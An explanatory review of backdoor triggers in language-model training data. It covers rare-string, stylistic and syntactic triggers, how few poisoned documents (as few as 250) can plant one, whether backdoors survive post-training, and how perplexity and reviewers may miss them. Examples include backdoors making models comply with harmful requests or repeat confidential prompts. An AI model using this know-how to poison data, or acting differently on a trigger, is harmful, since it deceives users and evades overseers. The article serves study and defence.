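# Backdoor triggers in language model training text: kinds, accidental activation and detection

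## What a trigger is and how training text teaches it

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model behave in a chosen way only when its input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a person can use it for months and see nothing odd. One way to plant a backdoor is to slip text into the model's training data. Microsoft, announcing its own detection research in 2026, contrasted this with ordinary malware, which is hostile code that a scanner can look for in the files. A backdoor planted through training text adds no code, and its rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that hold everything else the model has learned.

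### How a model learns from text

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German title of a paper by Einstein, whose 12 words become 27 tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In another example from the textbook, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". To generate text, such as a chatbot's answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

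Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After each prediction, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the actual next token slightly more probable in that context, regardless of who wrote the text or why.

Mid-training comes next and uses a smaller, selected dataset, which typically contains more code, mathematics and instruction-like text, mixed with general text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, usually falls to nearly zero during this stage.

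Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on example requests with good answers, then on pairs of answers where one is preferred over the other, and then on problems whose answers a program can check.

The amount of text varies widely between training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model family of that name used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training, and a further 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens. Reading the mid-training data alone would take one person over 600 years at 300 tokens a minute without sleep. A developer's claim to have reviewed its training data can therefore only mean that programs filtered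 the data and people looked at samples.

### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $T$ for the trigger and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Then

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
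p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $p^{b}$ is the baseline, the distribution of outputs the model gives in normal use, and $p^{t}$ is the target, the distribution it gives when the trigger is present. The same weights produce both, so there is no separate hidden model to find. Because the target is a distribution, the target behaviour need not be a fixed sentence. For example, it could be replying in French, which covers an unlimited number of replies.

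The condition $T \in x$ fits best when the trigger is a string of characters, which is either in the input or not. When the trigger is a topic, a writing style or a date, the condition has to mean that the input has that feature, and it is less clear which inputs do. Even for strings, dividing inputs into those with the trigger and those without it is a simplification, because Bullwinkel and colleagues could often activate a backdoor with only part of its trigger.

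*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example of how training text produces such a policy. The team built a family of French-English models and planted two backdoors in them so that other researchers would have something realistic to study. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German. For each trigger, the team scattered 25,600 poisoned documents through the pretraining data, and the model was trained on each document once. A poisoned document begins in natural English, then contains the Latin phrase, and continues in the other language.

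On an ordinary English page, the next token is almost always English, so training raises the probability of English tokens. In a poisoned document, the token just after the Latin phrase is French, so training raises the probability of French tokens in similar contexts. These contexts share the Latin phrase, which ordinary English pages lack. With enough repetitions, the model learns something close to the equation above, continuing in French when the phrase is present and in English when it is absent. Surprisingly few repetitions can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a different backdoor with 250 documents.

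The models learned the rule well. Godey and colleagues tested them on 1,000 web documents newer than their training data. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, switched to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6% of the time. The largest, with 24 billion, did so 99.3% and 99.0% of the time. The poison made up well under 0.01% of the training tokens.

Researchers partly understand what happens inside the model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, ran the Gaperon models on the real trigger phrase and on made-up Latin phrases of the same length. They then copied internal signals from the runs with the real phrase into the runs with made-up ones, one component at a time, to see which made the target language more likely. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's layers. It then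 passed through attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers identified the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language. Roughly three to six heads were in both groups, far more than expected by chance. The trigger therefore seems to be a new way to activate an ability the model already had.

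The German trigger has been harder to study. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model and reports that preliminary measurements of this trigger were too noisy to interpret. The paper notes that German was scarce in the training data and says the noise is consistent with the model having learned too little German for these methods to identify the mechanism. The trigger still made the model of that size switch to German on 98.3% of Godey and colleagues' test documents. Both studies concern one harmless kind of backdoor, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful ones work the same way.

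In the Gaperon example, the trigger is the Latin phrase, the target behaviour is the switch of language, and the poisoned document is the whole text that links the two. These are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to bad claims about detection. A reviewer who has never heard of the Latin phrase may still notice an English page that turns into French halfway down, because the document itself shows the target behaviour. This is even clearer with the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, which makes a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contains hundreds of random tokens, so it would look broken even if the trigger were an ordinary English phrase. When the target behaviour reads like normal text, the trigger may be the only odd thing in the document, and even that may look normal.

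### Perplexity and attack success rate

A common way to put a number on how odd a text looks is perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a given language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$
\text{perplexity}(w_1 \ldots w_N) = P(w_1 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}
$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The power $-1/N$ turns that into an average per token, so that long and short texts are comparable, and flips it, so that improbable texts get high scores.

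Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate perplexity with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. The text is "red red red red blue". Model A gives every word a probability of one third, so the text has probability $(1/3)^5$ and a perplexity of exactly 3, the number of equally likely choices for each word. Model B has learned that red is common and gives it 0.8, with 0.1 each for the others. Under model B, the text has probability $0.8^4 \times 0.1 = 0.04096$ and a perplexity of about 1.89. The text "blue blue blue blue blue" has a perplexity of 10 under model B but still 3 under model A. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model, so a page of legal Latin may have a much higher perplexity under one model than under another.

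Backdoor researchers measure perplexity in both the training data and the finished model's output. Godey and colleagues sorted French web pages partly by perplexity and partly by a quality classifier, then discarded the lower groups to select well-written text, not to remove poison. Souly and colleagues measured the model's output and counted their gibberish backdoor as working when the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 50. In the successful runs, the rise exceeded 200. A statement that a backdoor "has high perplexity" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows whether it refers to the training data or the output.

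The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If 1,000 test prompts contain the trigger and the model switches language on 989 of them, the rate is 98.9%. Most backdoor papers report this rate as their main result, but it is incomplete, because a model that answered every prompt in French, with or without the trigger, would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report how often a model with their language-switching backdoor keeps to its language when the prompt has no trigger, and when it contains a similar-looking but different phrase. A false trigger rate counts the failures on these two tests, though studies differ on which inputs to include.

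### Who could plant a trigger, and who might notice

The person with the least access is an outsider who publishes a web page and waits for a crawler to collect it. Souly and colleagues consider this practical, based on earlier work on web-scale datasets. The outsider can also use an existing address by buying an expired domain that a dataset still points to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of official advice, lists expired domains among the sources of compromised data.

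A data supplier is closer to the training process. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could join such a workforce, though they add that researchers have not studied the feasibility of this well. Official guidance issued by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) jointly with American and other agencies lists the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as separate risks. A supplier can also pass on poisoned text without knowing it.

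An employee who assembles the training mixture can add a document to it directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for an adversary with full control over training, which would include such an employee, but they have in mind someone who uploads a finished backdoored model to a public repository.

Data reviewers see documents, or at least scores and samples, before the model is trained, and can catch a strange trigger or a strange target behaviour. Model testers have the finished model but may never see the data, so they do not know what to type. Souly and colleagues observe that standard evaluations can miss a backdoor because the behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. Users know least, but there are so many of them that they type things no tester would think of.

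A trigger can therefore be hard to notice in a document and easy to set off by accident, or the other way round. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) has examples of both from classifiers that label a review as positive or negative. In one, the trigger is the meaningless letter pair "tq", and in another it is the word "completely". A person checking training reviews would pass over "completely" but might well pause at "tq". However, people often write "completely" in reviews, and each use would presumably risk setting off the backdoor, whereas almost nobody types "tq" by accident.

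How often users activate a backdoor by accident depends heavily on how common its trigger is in ordinary prompts. Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day and its model has a backdoor that nearly always fires when the trigger appears. If the trigger is a word found in one prompt in a thousand, the backdoor will fire about a thousand times a day. If it is a string found in one prompt in ten billion, the backdoor will fire about once in 27 years. Users are also more likely to notice and complain about some target behaviours, such as an unexpected reply in French, than others, such as slightly worse advice.

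So "stealthy" is a poor word for a trigger unless the writer says who it is hidden from, which depends heavily on the kind of trigger. In every example below, the target behaviour is a harmless reply in French.

| Kind of trigger | What switches the backdoor on | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-string | A fixed sequence of characters that hardly occurs in ordinary text | Three Latin words in a set order |
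| Ordinary-string | A harmless-looking string that occurs naturally in some settings | A company's name in a file path |
| Stylistic | A manner of writing or a sentence structure | A request written in rhyming couplets |
| Semantic | A topic or meaning, whatever the wording | Any question about growing tomatoes |
| Situational | A fact about when or where the model is running | The date supplied to the model is a Sunday |

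## Rare strings and fixed phrases

Most measurements of backdoors in language models concern rare-string triggers. These are also the easiest kind to plant, because little other training text contains the string and weakens its link to the planted behavior. Suppose 250 poisoned documents link a string to a switch into French. If the string appears nowhere else in the training data, French follows it every time. If it also appears on 10,000 ordinary English pages, French follows it only about 2.4% of the time. The model then mostly learns to continue in English, unless something else distinguishes the poisoned documents.

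Rarity also helps a backdoor survive later training. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) point out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a trigger as common as "the" would probably fire on unrelated text and be noticed, and that later training would overwrite it. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training on text that lacks the token leaves its embedding almost unchanged, so the embedding of a trigger that never appears again keeps most of the changes from the poisoned training.

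In some experiments, rare trigger words have only a small advantage over common ones. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) tested trigger words of different frequencies in classifiers that rate reviews. Rarer words worked better, and common ones led the models to mistake clean reviews for triggered ones, but most of the words had success rates close to 100%. However, the usual set-up added a poisoned copy of every training review, so half the training set was poisoned and the clean text could do little to counteract it. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports a clearer effect in models that describe computer code. Its experiments varied only the frequency of one token in a fixed trigger. Rare or unseen tokens raised the attack success rate and lowered the false trigger rate.

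The same rarity makes a trigger easy to spot by counting words. *BFClass* (2021) plots how often each word occurs in a classifier's training data against how consistently it appears with one label, and rare triggers are obvious outliers. Pretraining text has no labels, so this check does not apply directly to language models.

### Early triggers in classifiers

Most early experiments used small models that sort texts into categories, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) used a whole sentence as the trigger, such as a remark about having seen a 3D film at the weekend. They added it to some negative reviews in a set of 10,000 film reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. At a poison rate of 1%, or about 100 reviews, the model rated around 95% of negative reviews containing the sentence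 as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within 2% of a clean model's.

A year later, Kurita and colleagues used five letter pairs as triggers, including "cf" and "tq". In their scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned model, and a victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. In most settings, the triggers flipped nearly all negative verdicts on film reviews to positive, compared with 4.2% in a clean model. The attacker controls the model's weights, so the result does not show what poisoned text could do alone.

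Other researchers used familiar names as triggers. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes a classifier that treats any text containing "James Bond" as positive, and a language model that produces negative sentences after "Apple iPhone". *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) put the "James Bond" trigger in instruction data, the example requests and answers used in post-training. The effect spread to other tasks, so the model also classified insults as harmless if they contained the name. Souly and colleagues, reviewing this work, say that as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough. Unlike a rare string, "James Bond" also appears in plenty of clean text.

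### How many poisoned documents it takes

Until 2025, researchers running pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, that share would be billions of poisoned tokens, which would make large models much harder to attack than small ones. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

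The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran each setup with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. To test the models, they used 300 prompts with and without the trigger, a short made-up tag, and compared the perplexity of the outputs.

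With 250 documents, the gibberish backdoor worked at every size. With 100, it did not work. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison rate was

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%
$$

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data at the standard ratio. The poison rate was more than 20 times lower for the largest model, but the backdoor still worked about as well. The models also learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between. This was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

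The team then tested a backdoor in which three Latin words trigger a switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training a half-trained public model, Pythia, which has 6.9 billion weights, with poison mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate. In another test, they trained copies of Pythia from three points in its training on batches made entirely of poison. Each copy learned the backdoor within about four batches, although one had already been trained on four times as much clean text as another.

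Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama, a model family from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the results, with $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples and $n$ for the size of the whole dataset:

$$
\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact figure means little, but it does show that the number needed depends only weakly on the amount of clean data.

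The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" across dataset sizes, but it depends on the training settings. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. On the smallest dataset, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

### Precision and decay

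A model could learn a broader rule than the attacker intended, such as switching to German after anything that looks like Latin. Souly and colleagues tested for this with near-triggers, which are phrases that look similar to the trigger, and counted how often the model continued in English. Poisoning Pythia lowered this near-trigger accuracy somewhat, so the model sometimes switched after the wrong phrase. Further clean training brought it back to almost 100%, so the model seems to have learned a loose rule first and narrowed it later. A tester who types something close to the trigger is therefore more likely to activate the backdoor soon after the poisoning than at the end of a long training run.

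A poisoned copy of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor.

Clean training also weakened the backdoor, but slowly. When the team trained Pythia for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, attack success fell by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

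### What the gibberish result leaves open

The 250-document result from Souly and colleagues concerns gibberish, an unusually easy target because the model only has to abandon its normal predictions and almost any nonsense counts as success. They chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model could follow instructions. They leave open whether subtler behaviour needs more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same reservation about backdoors that would steal data, and adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading models. Press accounts and policy documents can easily overstate the result as showing that 250 documents can make any model do anything.

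The German switch is better evidence that the pattern is not limited to gibberish, because the model has to write real German. But it does not show that 250 documents would be enough. Four batches of Pythia's training data contain about 4,000 passages. The minimum may be well below that, since the team also found that models learn less from each poisoned example when a batch contains many of them.

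*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more demanding target, a hidden call to a software tool by an AI agent. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250. By contrast, *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* found that 20 poisoned samples among 454,000 could plant a backdoor in models that describe Java code. These studies used different models, training stages and definitions of success, so their numbers do not show which target is harder, and the figure of 250 applies to one target in one set-up.

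### Whether post-training removes the backdoor

A backdoor planted in pretraining data has to survive post-training, which the developer controls. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test directly whether this happens. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained the models as chatbots.

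Three of the four attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt word for word, or comply with harmful requests. Repeating the prompt can expose a company's confidential instructions. The fourth attack used no trigger and aimed to give the model a general bias, such as a preference for one brand of printer or a belief that California is larger than Texas.

The gibberish backdoor survived best. In some models, every reply to a triggered prompt was gibberish, while replies to ordinary prompts were no stranger than a clean model's. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived and worked better in larger models, and the planted biases remained. Only the backdoor for harmful requests failed. Its trigger often made answers incoherent but no longer made the models measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such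 a complex response. Their standard for persistence is lenient, since they count a backdoor as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with a clean model.

They also lowered the poison rate for the gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps. The backdoor still worked after post-training at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but did not clearly work at 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues needed 420,000 tokens, which is between those amounts, so the two results are fairly consistent.

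The studies seem to disagree about whether post-training removes backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. One possible explanation is that post-training removes only the behaviours it trains against. Safety training discourages answering harmful requests, and the stand-in discouraged answers in German. Ordinary post-training has no examples that discourage gibberish after a strange tag, because the tag never appears in the data.

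This is a guess from a few small experiments, and there is evidence against it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that safety training did not remove. However, they did so by fine-tuning a finished model, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is a realistic substitute for poisoning pretraining data.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested biases planted without a trigger and found that larger models kept less of them after instruction tuning. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that triggered backdoors in command-line agents grew stronger with model size, up to the largest they tried, 4 billion weights. Even there, their rare string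 worked on only 10.5% of prompts after post-training, against 92.7% for an ordinary-looking string, so a trigger that is easy to learn may still work poorly in use.

### Harmless backdoors for research

Zhang and colleagues urged developers to plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and to check what remained at the end. The Gaperon models, which have Latin triggers for French and German, come close to this. Godey and colleagues trained them on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, while the largest run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion. The gap is even wider for small models, since the smallest Gaperon model was trained on more than 1,300 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in the runs by Souly and colleagues. Companies today train small models at ratios much closer to the Gaperon figure.

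The team published the models, hundreds of their intermediate versions and the training data, so other researchers can study how the models learn the trigger during training. They can also test whether a detection method finds the known backdoor, which isn't possible when a backdoor is only suspected.

A harmless target has practical advantages. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* notes that training a model to misbehave after a trigger can also make it behave worse when the trigger is absent. Harm is also hard to score, whereas a program can easily tell French from English.

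Each Gaperon trigger had about a hundred times as many poisoned documents as the 250 in the gibberish experiment, so the models do not show how few would have been enough.

### Rare strings and phrases of common words

A fixed trigger phrase can still work when its words are reordered. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* tested the three words of Gaperon's French trigger in all six possible orders. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four others worked about 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. But shuffling the nine tokens across the words stopped the model from recognising the trigger. According to the paper, the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then adds up the signals from the three words. A sum does not depend on order, so this does not fully explain why complete reversal worked less often.

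The model therefore treats this trigger more like a set of three rare words than an exact string. That works because each Latin word is rare in English text. Dai and Chen's remark about a 3D film, by contrast, consists of common words that appear in countless clean documents unconnected to the target behaviour, and only their combination is rare. A model that responded to the separate words would constantly make errors on ordinary text, and training on clean text would correct it. So the model has to learn the combination, which clean text seldom contains and training therefore seldom corrects.

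Reviewers can also spot an odd string more easily than a phrase of common words, and perplexity checks are well suited to detecting one. However, Chen and colleagues also used zero-width characters, which are invisible to a reader but which a program that lists every character in a file would find immediately.

Rarity also depends on the kind of text. "cf" and "mb" were rare in the books from which Kurita and colleagues chose their triggers, but scholars write "cf." in footnotes to mean "compare", and many people write "mb" for megabytes. A backdoor with these triggers might activate by accident far more often in a model that processes academic papers or answers questions about computer storage than in a film-review classifier.

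## Writing style, grammar and the speaker as triggers

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines style as patterns of word choice and sentence construction that do not depend on meaning. Two inputs with the same stylistic trigger may share no words. If the trigger is rhyming couplets, questions about tomatoes and income tax will both activate it when written as couplets, but not when written in plain prose. Scanners that search a finished model for a fixed string therefore have little to find.

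In practice, style triggers and string triggers overlap. Text in the style of the King James Bible is full of words such as "unto" and "thou", and a model might learn to respond only to those words. The trigger an attacker intends can therefore differ from the one the model learns.

Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers from 2021 and 2022, though researchers still use these triggers as test cases, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

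### Sentence structure as the trigger

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence pattern as the trigger. They used software to rewrite some of the training texts so that they opened with a subordinate clause. For example, "I water the tomatoes when it is dry" could become "When it is dry, I water the tomatoes". They gave these texts the label they wanted the classifier to produce. They poisoned 20% of the training examples, or 30% when they planned to fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards.

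The team tested the attack on two models, an LSTM (an older design) and BERT (an early pretrained language model), using film reviews, offensive posts and news topics. The attack succeeded 93% to 98% of the time on the LSTM and 98% to nearly 100% of the time on BERT. After BERT was fine-tuned on clean data, the success rate was still between 92% and nearly 100%. BERT was also better at telling rewritten reviews from originals (97% correct, against 78% for the LSTM). The team suggests that more capable models may be easier to backdoor because they learn abstract features better.

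Translating the triggered film reviews into Chinese and back lowered the success rate against BERT only from 98% to 92%, although it halved the rate for rare-word triggers. Rewriting the reviews into plain subject-and-verb sentences lowered the success rate from 98% to 62%. So BERT had learned to respond to the sentence structure, but probably not to that alone.

Another experiment supports this. The team tried six sentence patterns as triggers, and the rarer ones worked slightly better. The rarest, found in 0.01% of the training reviews, had a success rate of 96.9%, compared with 88.9% for the most common, found in 32%. BERT had presumably learned to recognise other traces of the rewriting software, because its accuracy on ordinary reviews was only about four points lower with the most common pattern than with the rarest. If it had simply labelled every review with the most common pattern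 positive, it would have misjudged roughly a sixth of all reviews, assuming that half are negative. People who naturally write such sentences may then be less likely to activate the backdoor than its description suggests, and people who use similar software more likely.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP*, used triggers with no repeated wording. A language model wrote a new sentence to follow each text, and that sentence was the trigger. The attack success rate was about 94% on the same three tasks. The team also trained the classifier to ignore a sentence written for a different text. Without this training, mismatched sentences often activated the backdoor too, and the classifier kept the correct label for only 45% of news articles, compared with 91% with the training. The classifier trained without this step seems to have learned to recognize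 the generator's writing.

### Writing style as the trigger

In their style study, Qi and colleagues used software to rewrite texts in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry or song lyrics. They tested BERT and two smaller variants on film reviews, hate speech and news topics. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases, slightly less often than attacks that used inserted words or sentences. However, the team also added a second training task to make the models remember the style, and someone who only contributes text could not add such a task. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) explores the same kind of trigger, on the grounds that inserted words distort a sentence and leave visible oddities.

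Style triggers can be much harder to plant in a modern language model when the attacker controls only some of the training text and not the training itself. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to add a fixed sentence to their answers when a request was in a given style. Poison made up 20% of the training data. With ordinary fine-tuning, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights added the sentence for 11% of requests in Shakespearean style, 10.5% in poetic style and 2% in legal style. A fixed trigger sentence worked 74.5% of the time. When the team changed the training objective, the Shakespearean rate rose by 83 percentage points.

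### How much of the success is due to the backdoor

Rewriting a text can change a model's answer even when the model has no backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested rewritten texts on clean classifiers as well as poisoned ones. The clean classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label to between 79% and 91% of the restyled texts.

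The team found two reasons. Some of the restyled texts were so unlike the training data that the classifier could not label them reliably. This applied to 21% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry, according to a perplexity test. In other cases the software had changed the meaning. One restyled review came out as praise for the director, so "positive" was the right answer.

Qi and colleagues had already published evidence for this objection. In a separate experiment, they fooled clean classifiers more than 90% of the time by restyling film reviews, although they could try several styles on each review.

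Shen and colleagues propose measuring the difference between the two models:

$$
\text{ASRD} = \left| \text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}} \right|
$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and both models receive the same triggered texts. Suppose the poisoned model classifies 94 of 100 negative reviews in biblical style as positive, and a clean model classifies 80 of them as positive. The corrected figure is then 14 percentage points. The table gives the team's results for BERT.

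| Trigger | Task | Poisoned model (%) | Clean model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Film reviews | 100 | 8.92 | 91.08 |
| Rare words | Offensive posts | 100 | 8.24 | 91.76 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 98.18 | 25.46 | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive posts | 99.19 | 3.76 | 95.43 |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 94.70 | 79.98 | 14.72 |
| Biblical style | News topics | 97.64 | 83.27 | 14.37 |
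| Biblical style | Hate speech | 90.67 | 89.55 | 1.12 |

Across all the styles, tasks and models, the difference for style triggers ranged from 0.2 to 17.8 points. Sentence-structure triggers did much better, and their reported success rate on news topics is probably too low. For poisoned BERT on that task, the original results from Qi and colleagues show a success rate of 99.92% and an accuracy of 94.09% on ordinary news. Shen and colleagues give 94.09% as the success rate.

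The corrected measure also has a weakness, because a small difference can mean either a weak backdoor or a test that leaves little room to see one. If a clean model already gives the attacker's label to 80% of the texts, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. In the biblical film reviews, the backdoor added 14.7 of a possible 20 points, so it may have changed about three quarters of the answers that could still change. In the hate-speech test, it added 1.1 of a possible 10.5 points, which is weak even as a share of the possible gain. It would be better to test with rewritten texts that a clean model still classifies correctly.

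The objection matters less when a clean model would almost never show the target behaviour. For example, a clean model does not switch to French because a question rhymes, so there is almost no baseline rate to subtract. But the objection matters a great deal for behaviours such as refusing a request or giving vaguer advice, which a clean model might also show when a request is oddly worded.

### Naturalness and preserved meaning

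Researchers have tried to meet the objection partly by measuring the quality of the rewriting. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a security review, measures the rise in perplexity and grammatical errors, and how similar the original and rewritten texts are in meaning. To compare meaning, it uses a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compares the lists.

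The similarity score also depends on wording. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) reports that texts with an inserted word or altered character score as closer to the original than full rewrites do. A review with a meaningless string inserted in the middle may therefore score higher than a faithful paraphrase. When people labelled the poisoned texts for the same paper, they found the fewest labelling errors in those rewritten by a large language model. Texts in common styles, such as tweets, were more likely to keep the right label than texts in rare styles, such as that of the Bible.

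Changing a text's sentence structure can raise or lower its perplexity, depending on the original text. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised the average perplexity of news articles from 107 to 250, but lowered that of film reviews from 359 to 238 and that of offensive posts from 2,270 to 406. The rewriting software seems to tidy up messy text but make well-edited text worse. Ordinary text also varies too much for one perplexity threshold to suit every source. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), clean news averages 52 and clean text from a hate-speech dataset averages 660.

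People do not always notice triggers that raise perplexity. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered film reviews with 160 ordinary ones and asked three annotators which ones a machine had altered. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if people find most of the altered texts and raise few false alarms. The F1 score was 87 for an inserted sentence, 73 for rare words and 10 for sentence structure. Yet the rare words raised perplexity more than the inserted sentence did.

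The score of 10 is good evidence that people struggle to spot these reviews one at a time. Counting sentence patterns across the whole dataset would reveal the poisoning immediately. The sentence pattern occurred in 0.01% of the 6,920 original training reviews, which is about one review, and a poison rate of 20% would add nearly 1,400 more.

### Styles have blurred edges

A request can be slightly formal, very formal or formal for only one paragraph. Training sets a boundary between requests that are formal enough to activate the backdoor and those that aren't, but neither the attacker nor a tester knows exactly where it is.

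Wei and colleagues measured false triggers on 200 customer-support tickets. They put the trigger rule in a hidden system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, instead of training the models on poisoned text. The results show how well a model recognises a style when given a description and examples, which is a different task from learning the style from training data.

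| Trigger | GPT-3.5 success (%) | GPT-3.5 false triggers (%) | GPT-4 success (%) | GPT-4 false triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 85.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Biblical | 89.5 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Poetic | 69.0 | 17.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 |
| Shakespearean | 3.0 | 2.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 |
| Informal | 73.0 | 4.5 | 59.5 | 0.0 |
| Legal | 85.0 | 26.5 | 83.5 | 0.0 |
| Step-by-step | 94.5 | 10.5 | 88.0 | 0.0 |
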